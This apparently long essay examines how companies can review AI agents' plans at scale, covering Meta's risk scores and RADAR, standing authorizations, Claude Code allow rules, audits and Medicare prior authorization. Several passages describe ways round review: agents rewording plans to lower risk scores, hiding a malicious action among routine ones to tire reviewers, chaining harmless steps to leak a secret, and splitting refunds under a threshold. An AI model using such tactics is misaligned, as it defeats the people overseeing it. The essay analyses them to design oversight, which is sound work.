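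Meta blocks the riskiest 5 percent of changes on weekends, when few engineers are available to fix faults, and the riskiest half around Black Friday, when its systems are busiest. An engineer whose change is blocked can wait, rework it, or ask a manager for an exception. Some teams used to freeze large parts of the code at such times. According to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), during one 2024 event engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have held back, "with minimal production impact". Meta doesn't give the number of incidents.

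Amazon's Prime Video could make a similar switch. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) notes that its freezes block every change, although only about 5 percent cause incidents. On data from 2024, the model in that study caught 78.8 percent of the risky changes, and 92.6 percent of the changes it flagged were risky. If 50 of 1,000 changes were risky, the model would flag about 43 changes, 39 of them correctly, and miss 11. At Meta, only about 1 in 600 changes causes an incident, which makes such accurate flagging far harder.

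A threshold may save no work on difficult cases. In Turan's test on 125 mostly hard actions, the software had to escalate almost every safe action to catch every dangerous one.

### RADAR, stage by stage

Meta now also uses the score to let some changes skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). Changes per developer had risen by 51 percent in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and reviewers were getting to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours.

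Meta approves some mechanical edits in bulk. Every other change has to pass all the stages, and goes to a person if it fails any of them.

1. **Author.** RADAR separates changes written by people from those written by automated tools, because the two carry different risks.
2. **Eligibility.** RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, and anything that needs additional reviews. A human author must have a suitable role and belong to a team that responds to faults. Some AI tools need a clean record.
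3. **Risk score.** By default, a person's change must be among the safest 5 percent. An AI tool's change must be among the safest 20 percent, or the safest 50 percent if Meta has put the tool on a trusted list.
4. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and looks for safe kinds of change, such as added tests or the removal of unused code, and for danger signs, such as bugs and security holes. It approves a change only if it finds no danger sign and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
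5. **Automatic tests.** The results of Meta's usual tests must be acceptable.
6. **Merging.** RADAR merges an AI tool's change after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can merge immediately and get a review afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, it needs no human review at all.

Each organisation within Meta can adjust these rules. One has set the threshold for automated tools so loosely that the risk score hardly matters, and relies on the AI review instead.

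### Is RADAR as good as human review?

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, handling as many as 25,000 in a day. After Meta relaxed the threshold from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent, RADAR approved 60 percent of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier approval rate, so the size of the increase is unknown.

People reverted RADAR's changes at one third of the rate for other changes, and those changes caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. Most of this difference could come from selection, because RADAR deliberately picks low-risk changes. The ratios therefore don't show that automated review is as good as human review. In the 2024 test of the risk score, the safer half of changes caused about one eighth as many incidents as the riskier half, though RADAR reviewed none of them. RADAR is more selective than that,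 because it also excludes sensitive code and anything its AI reviewer flags.

Both rates are also per change that RADAR reviewed, including the 38 percent it didn't merge. If all the reverts and incidents came from the changes it merged, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then be a little over half the rate for other changes, and the incident rate about one thirty-first. A footnote in the paper seems to mean that a human reviewer would have caught none of RADAR's incidents, but Meta's own experts made that judgment after the event.

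The score may understate the risk of skipping review. Colleagues normally review every change at Meta before it goes live, so the incidents in the 2024 data came from changes that had passed review. Suppose a certain kind of change often contains a mistake that reviewers always catch. Such changes will have caused no incidents, so a model that learns from incidents will rate them as safe, even though they would be unsafe without review.

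A fair comparison would randomly assign eligible changes to RADAR or to a person and count the incidents in each group. At 25,000 changes a day, Meta could probably collect enough data in a few weeks. The test could also check whether safety held after the move to the 50 percent threshold. Adams and colleagues report that safety stayed stable, but they give the revert and incident ratios only for the whole period, not separately for before and after the move.

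The paper reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the time to close a change, which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100 percent. Adams and colleagues compared the median time from publishing a change to closing it for RADAR's changes and human-reviewed ones, but they don't publish the two medians. DX's newsletter article *what are code reviews even for* gives the result as 3.3 times faster, or a reduction of roughly 70 percent. If Meta meant that human-reviewed changes took 330 percent longer, the reduction would be 77 percent. Simple changes probably close faster anyway, so RADAR may not account for all of the saving.

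### An example with 1,000 plans

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 plans, of which 10 are dangerous, and a score flags 100 plans that include 6 of the dangerous ones. Adams and colleagues use the same proportions to illustrate what the Diff Risk Score is meant to achieve. Reviewers with 25 hours could spend 90 seconds on every plan or 15 minutes on each flagged one.

| | Time needed | Share of dangerous plans caught when read | Dangerous plans stopped |
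|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 1,000 quickly | 25 hours | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| Read the 100 flagged plans carefully | 25 hours | 50% | 3 |
| Read all 1,000 carefully | 250 hours | 50% | 5 |

The 13.6 percent is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, and the 50 percent is an assumption. Triage stops more dangerous plans than quickly reading everything only if reviewers catch more than about 23 percent of the dangerous plans that are flagged. They may not, because even testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it only about 17 percent of the time. At that rate, triage would stop 1 dangerous plan instead of the 1.4 that quick reading would stop, but reviewers would read only a tenth as many plans.

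Reviewers may do better when they read only the high-risk plans, because they have ten times as long for each plan and 6 in 100 of the plans they read are dangerous, rather than 1 in 100. Participants in Yan's study, who saw bad requests far more often than that, stopped about 60 percent of them.

Triage may also protect reviewers from attempts to wear them out. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many routine ones. When the software escalated 88 percent of routine actions to reviewers, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time with 50 routine actions as cover. When it escalated 26 percent, the attack always failed until the attacker used about 100 routine actions. These results depend on the fatigue curve Turan assumed.

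In the example, 4 dangerous plans go ahead unread, however good the reviewers are. Only a better score, a lower threshold or some other check can stop them. An automated approver could read the other 900 plans cheaply, but it would help less if the harmless appearance that gave a dangerous plan a low score also misled the approver.

### Dangerous plans that look routine

Some of the worst failures come from changes that nobody would flag. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. Many are routine, but a few cause severe outages through subtle interactions, incomplete validation or wrong settings, and these causes may lie outside the text of the change. At Knight Capital, for example, a risk score based on the new code could not have accounted for a technician failing to copy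 it to one of the eight servers. Changes to settings are also a large source of incidents at Meta, which describes its models for scoring them as less mature than those for code.

A risk score based only on the chance of an incident leaves out the size of the loss. Suppose one plan has a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 million. The average loss is $100 for the first and $10,000 for the second, but a ranking by probability treats the first plan as much riskier. Ranking by average loss would put the second plan first, but the company would have to estimate the size of a disaster it has never had, and a model trained on past incidents has little data for that.

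Several harmless-looking plans can also add up to a harmful one. In Turan's example, an agent reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file, and each step looks acceptable by itself. Several agents may also do damage together even if each one follows the rules. If people review only refunds above $100, an agent could issue 500 refunds of $90 and give away $45,000 without any review. Scoring the whole sequence would help, and so would limits on running totals, like those that brokers must apply to orders. Both require somebody to track which actions belong together, which is hard when the actions pass through different systems.

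### Plans written to fit under the threshold

People change their plans when they know a score will decide who reads them. In a randomised trial at Meta, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested extra review for the riskiest 5 percent of code changes (*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*). Over five weeks, 7,981 changes got the usual review. For another 7,813, the software assigned an additional expert reviewer and warned the author if they tried to merge without resolving the risk. The author could override the warning by giving a reason.

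With the extra step, reviewers wrote 6 percent more comments and authors abandoned 13 percent more of their changes. The time from publishing to closing a change rose by only 0.45 percent. The share of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56 percent, because authors often reworked a flagged change until it no longer needed the additional reviewer.

Paraspatki and colleagues treat this as a reduction in risk, and it is one if the author cut out a dangerous part or added a way to switch the new feature off. But an author can also lower a score without making the change safer. An earlier version of Meta's score used the number of files in a change as a warning sign, so splitting a large change into several small ones could have made each look less risky. The trial didn't measure whether incidents fell, and the researchers acknowledge that a lower score is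 a model's output rather than an observed drop in risk.

AI agents could reword plans to lower their risk scores more often than people do. After a refusal, an agent can rewrite and resubmit its plan dozens of times while an engineer does it once. An agent trained to get plans approved quickly might also learn which wording scores low, even if nobody intended that. One partial defence is to keep the highest score that any version of a plan received, so that rewriting alone can't remove the need for review.

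### Who decides what counts as risky?

Any score must be built from or tested on examples of risky and safe plans, and people may not agree on which are which. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. For example, if two reviewers would agree on 40 percent of cases by chance and actually agree on 71 percent, their agreement is 31 points above chance out of a possible 60, which gives a kappa of about 0.52.

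The cautious reviewer and the one who applied company rules strictly agreed fairly well, at 0.71. The pragmatic reviewer agreed much less with either of them, at 0.42 and 0.47. So the reviewers differed mainly in how much risk they would accept, and more data wouldn't settle that. Choosing a threshold means choosing how much risk to accept, even if the company thinks of it as a technical setting.

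Meta largely avoids the problem by defining risk as the chance of an incident, and its experts trace each incident to its cause. This works where harm shows up soon and somebody records it. Adams and colleagues concede that this definition misses faults that engineers fix without declaring an incident. A plan to e-mail every customer or change a hiring process may never leave a clear record of whether it did harm.

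Companies that sell agents mostly use fixed categories to decide which actions a person reviews. OpenAI said that Operator, its web-browsing agent, asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as e-mail, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's tools for building agents can ask the user to confirm an action, or hand control back so that a person can correct the details first. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets developers choose which actions need approval, and the reviewer can approve, edit or reject each one. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has marked as off limits.

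Categories are cruder than scores. A rule that every payment needs approval treats a $3 parking fee like a $30,000 invoice. But a person can check whether an action is a payment without trusting a model, and rewording the plan doesn't change that. A company can combine the two methods by always sending irreversible actions to a person and using a score for the rest.

### Thresholds that move with the backlog

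A company with too many plans waiting can shorten the queue by raising the risk threshold for review. In the 2024 data from Meta, flagging a tenth of all changes instead of half would cut the extra reading by 80 percent, but incidents among unflagged changes would rise from 35 to 176. A company with a hundredth as many changes would see the shorter queue the same day, but it would see only one or two more incidents over the three months that the data cover, and might put them down to bad luck.

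Meta extended RADAR to the safest 50 percent of changes while some of its large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. This may have been a good decision, since a company that starts cautiously should be able to relax a limit when results are good. But a backlog is not evidence that the next group of changes is safe. A relaxed threshold also needs an expiry date, because a temporary change can outlast its reason. Citigroup loosened a trading control for a real emergency and left it loose for two years.

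The company could instead set a limit on the share of dangerous plans it misses and adjust the threshold to stay within that limit. When reviewers fall behind, plans above the threshold would have to wait, or the agent would have to write fewer plans. Managers under pressure from faster rivals will find this hard to accept, so the person who can raise the threshold should not also be responsible for clearing the queue.

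## Can approval be given in advance through templates and standing rules?

Many plans follow the same pattern, so a company with too many to read can also review the pattern carefully once, as a template with blanks for the details, and let every plan that matches go ahead. The template then works as a standing authorization, which is permission given in advance for every action that meets stated conditions.

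### One review, many plans

In the break-even example, reviewing one plan cost $60 in labour. Suppose a few people spend a total of ten hours reviewing a template, at a cost of $2,400. If the company uses the template for only 10 plans, the review costs $240 a plan, four times as much as reviewing each plan separately. At 40 plans the costs are equal, and at 1,000 the template costs $2.40 a plan. The template also removes the wait for a reviewer. If each plan would have waited 4 hours at $50 an hour, using the template for 1,000 plans saves $200,000 in delay and $57,600 in labour.

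The saving has to cover the harm from plans that match the template but that individual review would have stopped. If each of these plans costs the company $100,000, a saving of $257,600 covers two but not three. The template therefore loses money if it lets through more than about one such plan in every 390.

A flaw in the template can do more damage, because every plan inherits it. Suppose people instead review the plans one at a time, and each reviewer has an independent 60 percent chance of spotting the flaw. The chance that the first five reviewers all miss it is about 1 percent. If the people who approve the template miss it, the flaw goes into every plan until somebody notices the damage.

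### Who may use a standing permission

IT departments call a change approved in advance a standard change, a term from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. Under *Change Management*, the rules that Metro State, a US university, wrote for its own systems, a standard change needs a defined trigger, documented and proven tasks, authority given in advance and, usually, low risk. Under the university's newer rules, in *Change Enablement*, staff don't reassess such a change each time and often handle it as an ordinary service request. So a technician asked to install a standard program on a laptop can do it without seeking approval. Any other change, except in an emergency, goes to someone with the authority to approve it.

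Nurses normally need a doctor's order for each patient before giving a vaccine. Hospitals and clinics use standing orders to let nurses or other staff decide who is eligible and vaccinate them without individual orders (Albert, Nowalk and colleagues, 2012, *Standing orders for influenza and pneumococcal polysaccharide vaccination*).

Armed forces give permission in advance through rules of engagement and, in air defence, through weapons control orders that say how freely units may fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, the US manual on countering air and missile threats, defines three levels:

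- Weapons free: units may fire at any target they haven't positively identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: units may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the rules of engagement. This is the normal level.
- Weapons hold: units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.

These definitions come from an edition that the military replaced in April 2023, but the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) still lists weapons control status as a tool for managing an air battle.

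| | Who gives approval in advance | Who may use it | What has to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard change | The IT department's change managers | Staff who handle the request | The trigger and the procedure |
| Standing order | A doctor or the institution | Nurses, pharmacists or other staff | The patient's age, illnesses and past vaccinations |
| Weapons control order | The area air defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority | Units in a particular area, for a particular time | The identity of the target |

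The weapons control levels differ mainly in how they treat an aircraft nobody has identified. A unit may fire at it under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Any template needs a similar rule for plans that don't clearly fit it, and the cautious rule is to send them to a person.

The manual also gives units more freedom to fire when the target is easier to recognise. Missile units can decide for themselves to fire at ballistic missiles, which have distinctive flight paths, but a higher headquarters normally makes decisions about aircraft, because they might be friendly. Even an easy identification can be wrong, as in 2003, when Patriot's software classified a British Tornado jet as a missile.

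### What happened when nurses could order the vaccine

Researchers have studied standing orders for vaccination, but the evidence is thinner than one might expect. *How to optimise the coverage rate of infant and adult immunisations*, a review of vaccination methods, reports that standing orders increased vaccination against influenza and pneumococcal disease, a common cause of pneumonia, more than computerised reminders did. After a reminder, a doctor still has to write the order, a step that a standing order removes.

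*Improving Vaccine Coverage Among Older Adults and High-Risk Patients*, a systematic review, found only one study that tested standing orders alone. In that study of outpatient clinics in Minnesota, pneumococcal vaccination among patients aged 19 to 64 with chronic illnesses rose from 10 to 23 percent at one site and from 24 to 60 percent at another. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused part of the rise, and 2 of its 13 measurements fell.

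These figures show how many people got a vaccine, but not whether it was the right one. Malhotra, Martin-Blais and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons learned from implementation of an electronic decision support tool*, checked this at two hospitals run by the University of California, Los Angeles. When a patient arrived, software prompted a nurse to assess whether the patient needed a pneumococcal vaccine and provided a ready-made order, by default for a vaccine called PPSV23. If the patient needed PCV13 instead, a doctor or other prescriber had to order it separately.

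The researchers compared the records of 440 patients vaccinated in the first half of 2018 with the national recommendations of the time. They found that 45.2 percent had received the correct vaccine. The vaccine was wrong in 63.2 percent of orders placed through the nurses' tool and 22.8 percent of those placed by a prescriber. The most common mistake was giving PPSV23 to someone who should have had PCV13. Pharmacists intervened in 35 cases, and their recommended change was correct in 32.

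The comparison isn't a fair test of nurses against doctors, because only prescribers could order PCV13. That restriction is also a likely cause of the errors. A nurse could finish the task at once by using the default, but many patients needed a vaccine that someone else had to order. Staff or AI agents who can either use a pre-approved template or wait for review may be similarly tempted to treat a doubtful case as a match for the template.

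A wrong vaccine isn't necessarily worse than none, and for nearly three quarters of the patients, this was their first pneumococcal vaccine of any kind. Malhotra and colleagues also report that the tool increased vaccination, but their sample includes only vaccinated patients.

### A fixed edit or a whole tool

Programmers who use coding agents write their own standing authorizations. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which run whatever code they receive. Anthropic considers these rules practically the same as allowing everything, because an agent that may run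 Python can write a Python program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had permitted almost anything. If they are shares of rule-writers, about half had, or roughly a quarter of all users. Even a quarter is a large share, though a settings file shows only what a user permitted, not what the agent did.

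Anthropic adds that the share is growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. One likely reason is that writing a rule ends an interruption immediately, while nothing reminds people to delete old rules. Companies can also widen their standing permissions, though more carefully than someone clicking a prompt away. Atlassian, which sells software for managing IT changes, advises customers to pre-approve a growing share of changes as they learn more about past incidents.

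In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's commands, but a command that matches a narrow allow rule skips this check. Allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code have no effect in auto mode, but they stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

A rule that names a tool is much broader than one that names an edit because a tool can do many things. Meta's system for approving code changes relies on the same distinction. Some of the changes come from codemods, which are programs that make the same kind of edit in many places, such as replacing an outdated command throughout the code. Adams and colleagues explain that if a codemod follows fixed rules, Meta's reviewers examine the codemod itself and can approve everything it produces as a class. Those changes skip both the risk score and the AI reviewer. If a language model writes the edits,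 its output may vary from one place to the next, so every change has to pass both checks.

Meta also gives an AI tool called RACER stored prompts for routine jobs, such as removing unused code. Unlike a fixed template, a stored prompt doesn't determine the result, and only 59 percent of RACER's changes were merged without a person revising them. Meta's approval of a prompt therefore only allows each resulting change to be checked automatically. The company caps each prompt at between 10 and 2,000 merged changes a day and permanently bars some prompts that have caused incidents or target sensitive code.

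Even a fixed edit can fail on unusual code. A codemod that renames a function everywhere might break a program that builds the function's name from pieces while it runs, because the old name never appears in full in the code. A reviewer can look for such exceptions before approving the codemod, but nobody can list everything an agent might do with Python.

### Conditions for advance approval

Advance approval is still a form of review if somebody has examined what the permission allows and can find out how people or agents are using it. Five conditions make this more likely:

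- The permission covers a narrow action, such as one kind of edit or one vaccine for one group of patients.
- Software can check whether a plan fits, using facts that don't come from whoever proposed the plan. "The payment is under $500 and goes to an existing supplier" is a test of this kind, and "the change is routine" isn't.
- The permission expires. The hospitals in Malhotra and colleagues' study introduced their tool in 2013, and in 2014 national advice recommended both PCV13 and PPSV23 for everyone aged 65 and over. In 2018 the tool's default was still only PPSV23. A compulsory review in 2015 might have corrected it.
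- A log records each use and the permission behind it. The hospitals recorded whether each vaccination came through the tool, and without those records the researchers couldn't have compared error rates.
- A named person owns the permission and can withdraw it. In air defence, the commander can tighten the weapons control status, and a "hold fire" order tells crews to stop even missiles already in flight if they can.

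All five would rule out most of the broad allow rules in Claude Code. They are harder to meet for plans written in ordinary language, because software can't easily tell whether a plan resembles one that managers approved last year. A language model could judge the resemblance, but it would then be an automated approver that makes its own errors.

### The template matched, and the computers crashed

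A 2024 failure at the security company CrowdStrike shows that a permission can meet most of these conditions and still allow a disastrous action. CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches Windows computers for signs of attack. The company sends out new detection rules without changing the program itself, and engineers write each rule from a template that the company has already tested.

According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, a new template passed a stress test on 5 March 2024. CrowdStrike released a rule based on it that day and three more in April, and all four worked. On 19 July it released two more rules, and Windows computers that received them began to crash.

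CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the template's definition, which listed 21 pieces of information for a rule to examine, and Falcon, which supplied only 20. The test and the first four rules accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never tried to read it. One of the July rules required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read memory past the end of its list, and the computer crashed.

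CrowdStrike used a program called the Content Validator to test fit automatically. It approved the July rule because it compared the rule with the template's definition, which listed 21 pieces of information, and not with the software that would run it. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the company said it had released the rules because of the March testing, its trust in the validator and the earlier successes. None of the four earlier rules had used the 21st piece of information, so their success was no evidence about it.

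The other conditions would have helped little. The template covered a narrow job, detecting attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs communicate, and the company knew which rules it had released and when. If the approval had expired after 90 days, engineers would have repeated the March test in early June, and the template would have passed again.

Running the July rule in a working copy of Falcon would have caught the error. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule, even one from an approved template. It also releases each rule in stages, first to a small group of computers and then to larger groups if no problems appear. Customers can choose when and where they receive updates. The company has put a check back on every use of the template, but software can do most of the checking. This process delays each rule somewhat, and customers stay exposed to a new kind of attack while a rule passes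 through the stages.

Releasing in stages works for Falcon because a crashed computer is obvious within minutes. It would not have helped the Los Angeles hospitals much, because a patient who gets the wrong pneumococcal vaccine usually shows no immediate sign of it. Researchers found those errors by reading 461 patient charts, years after the nurses gave the vaccines.

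## Can audits of a sample after the fact replace approval beforehand?

The researchers who found the wrong vaccines at the Los Angeles hospitals were doing an audit. A company can audit an AI agent's plans too, by letting every plan go ahead and having someone read a random sample afterwards. If the auditor reads 5 percent of the plans, the company avoids 95 percent of the reading, and no plan has to wait for approval.

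An audit lets the company correct repeated mistakes, and people who expect one may take more care. But it can't stop the first harm.

### How many bad plans go ahead before an audit finds one?

Suppose the auditor picks each plan with probability q, and the agent has carried out k bad plans. The chance that the sample leaves out one particular bad plan is 1 − q, and the chance that it leaves out all of them is (1 − q)^k. So the chance that it includes at least one is

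1 − (1 − q)^k

An auditor who reads a random 5 percent of plans has a 40 percent chance of reading at least one bad plan if there are 10, and a 95 percent chance if there are 60.

Auditors also recognise only a share d of the bad plans in their sample, so q × d replaces q in the formula. The table uses a 5 percent sample and two values of d, the 60 percent from the break-even example and the 13.6 percent that Anthropic's testers achieved.

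| Bad plans so far | Auditor recognises all | Recognises 60% | Recognises 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% | 7% |
| 60 | 95% | 84% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% | 49% |

An auditor may do better than someone approving the same plan beforehand, because the auditor can see what happened and has no agent waiting for an answer.

Finding a bad plan doesn't help until somebody acts on it. Suppose an agent carries out 100 plans a day, one of them bad, and the auditor reads a 5 percent sample and recognises 60 percent of the bad ones it contains. On average, the auditor first catches the 33rd bad plan. If the auditor works two weeks behind and the company then needs a week to fix the agent, another 21 bad plans go ahead, for a total of 54. Doubling the sample to 10 percent would cut the total to about 38. Reading the original 5 percent within a day would cut it to about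 41.

Some systems do their damage too quickly for an audit after the fact to stop it. Knight Capital's faulty trading program ran for only 45 minutes, so even an audit the same evening would have come too late.

### Does the threat of an audit deter anyone?

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumes that potential offenders compare what they would gain from an offence with what they could gain otherwise. Their expected loss depends on the probability of punishment, p, and its size, f. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product p × f matters, so a 10 percent chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 fine.

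In the two-firm example, a firm earned $260 more per plan by dropping review. If an inspector checks 5 percent of plans and always notices a missing review, a fine of more than $5,200 for each unreviewed plan found makes dropping review unprofitable. If the inspector checks 1 percent, the fine has to exceed $26,000. Becker notes that the second policy is cheaper for society, because inspections use up labour while a fine only transfers money. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and impose very large fines.

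Making audits very rare and fines very large has two problems. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a harsher punishment, and the statistical studies he cites of seven serious crimes usually found the same. The second problem is that a firm can't lose more than its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses people and firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause, and Shavell (2005) shows that they take part in risky activities too often. If an inspector checks one plan in 1,000, the largest possible fine costs the start-up with $200,000 in the bank an average of $200 a plan, less than the $260 it gains.

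A penalty is harder to define for the AI agent itself. An agent owns no money, so nobody can fine it. A company can restrict the agent's permissions or have the developer retrain it, but these measures correct past behavior, whereas Becker's offender holds back because of a punishment that hasn't happened yet. An agent might act more carefully if its instructions mention audits, but its owner can't rely on that.

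One advantage of correcting AI agents is that a single finding can lead to a fix in every copy that runs on the same model, whereas disciplining one careless employee doesn't retrain the others. But every copy will have had the flaw until then.

Audits therefore have to deter both the firm and the people who direct its agents. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

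### Rules beforehand or liability afterwards

Governments face a similar choice between making firms meet a safety rule before anything goes wrong and letting victims sue afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for making that choice. For AI agents, some of them favor approval beforehand and others favor audits afterwards.

- **Knowledge.** If a firm understands its risks better than a regulator does, liability lets it choose its own precautions. A travel agency knows its bookings better than any official, but it may know little about how its agent fails.
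- **Ability to pay.** The same limit on losses favours rules over liability for small firms whose agents could do a lot of damage.
- **Escaping a lawsuit.** A firm that victims can't identify has little to fear from the courts. Someone whose data leaks may never learn which company's agent leaked it.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability is cheaper to run, because courts examine only cases in which somebody claims harm. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, develops this point.

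In a 1983 draft of the 1984 article, Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints. Auditing a sample and fining violators falls between direct constraints and lawsuits. It costs more than waiting for lawsuits, but it can catch firms whose victims would never sue and careless work that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

Firms may sometimes prefer rules set beforehand. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that courts make mistakes, so even a careful firm risks losing a lawsuit, which discourages useful new activity. A safety standard set in advance can reduce that risk if complying with it lowers the firm's penalties or, in some situations, protects it from lawsuits entirely.

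### Medicare uses both methods

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, has tried both audits after the fact and approval beforehand on a large scale. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Contractors check claims before and after payment (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*), but doctors seldom need permission before they treat someone. If a check after payment shows that a claim broke the rules, Medicare can demand the money back, though it may not recover it from a supplier that has gone out of business.

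Medicare uses prior authorization for a few services with high rates of improper payment. A contractor decides before the treatment whether Medicare is likely to cover it. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) reports 3.1 million such reviews in fiscal year 2023, about 1 for every 390 of the 1.2 billion claims.

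Spending on several of these services fell sharply, according to figures from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme (*Prior Authorization and Pre-Claim Review Program Stats for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2025).

| Service | Last half-year before prior authorization began | April to September 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated non-emergency ambulance rides | $388m | $81m | −79% |
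| Certain back and knee braces | $65m | $16m | −75% |
| Neck fusion and implanted spinal stimulators | $101m | $72m | −29% |

These figures have no comparison group, and spending on the braces had already fallen by more than a third in the year before the requirement. Spending on artificial legs rose despite prior authorization, which CMS attributes to higher prices and wider coverage. The figures also can't show how many of the missing ambulance rides patients needed.

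Home health care gives a more direct comparison of the two methods. In six states, agencies that send nurses to patients' homes can choose to have a contractor check all their cases either before they submit the final bill or after Medicare has paid. In fiscal year 2024, 2,798 agencies chose the early check and 849 chose the late one. Others had different arrangements, including spot checks for agencies with good records.

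Contractors approved 97 percent of requests in the early check, but only 84 percent of the claims they reviewed by other methods, before or after payment. The agencies chose their own method, so the groups may differ. The early check also lets an agency fix a faulty file before it costs any money. Patients don't have to wait for care, because the nurse can start visiting before the agency sends in the request. Because the check comes before payment, Medicare seldom has to recover money.

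CMS also has another contractor re-examine a sample of the approvers' decisions. For ambulance rides, that contractor agreed with 681 of 707, or 96 percent. Yet ambulance suppliers won 45 percent of their appeals against refusals to pay. Suppliers probably appeal the cases they expect to win, and CMS says the usual reason for a reversal is a document that the first reviewer never had. An auditor who reads the same incomplete file will probably agree with the first reviewer, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that the decisions were right.

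### The 2026 pilot with AI

On 1 January 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It extends prior authorization to services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Six private companies review the requests using AI. A human clinician must review every denial, but approvals don't require this. A doctor can treat the patient without submitting a request, but Medicare's claims processors will then examine the claim in detail.

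Use of the targeted services fell in the pilot states. According to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15 percent from their earlier level, and the other targeted services by 19.5 percent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that services outside the pilot showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall. Neprash said the study couldn't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

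Approval beforehand can cause harm that an audit can't, by delaying or refusing good plans. Hanson reports that within three months of the launch, CMS had written to four of the six companies about problems such as backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of harm to patients. This is a critic's reading of the records, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS to get them. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous", while federal officials told KFF Health News that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs.

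Paying the companies a share of the value of the requests they deny is a weakness in the design. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but Becker's reasoning suggests that this isn't enough. Suppose a denial earns the company $500 and one in ten wrongly refused patients appeals and wins. If the company loses only its fee in those cases, each wrong denial still earns it an average of $450. CMS would have to charge more than $4,500 on top of the lost fee to make wrong denials lose money on average. The Congressional Research Service says the pilot includes financial penalties for denials that fail on appeal, but whether they deter wrong denials depends largely on their size.

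### Auditing whether anyone understands the work

An inspector who checks only whether a review took place can't tell a careful approval from a hasty one. In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues, who had found that people write fewer comments per line when they review code, proposed comprehension audits to test for the difference at companies developing the most advanced AI. The people responsible for a piece of AI research would have to show that they understand it.

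The auditors sample contributions, units of work such as a finished experiment, a new set of training data or a change to how the company trains its models. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes and hundreds of agent runs. The auditors pick some contributions at random and others because of signs that nobody looked closely at them. They can use AI to study the work, but they must be able to question the team and justify their grade from their own understanding.

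The team then gets short notice of a meeting, similar to an oral exam, that lasts perhaps 90 minutes. Members can use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one member has to know the answer to each important question about the design, the code or the process. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers generally can't.

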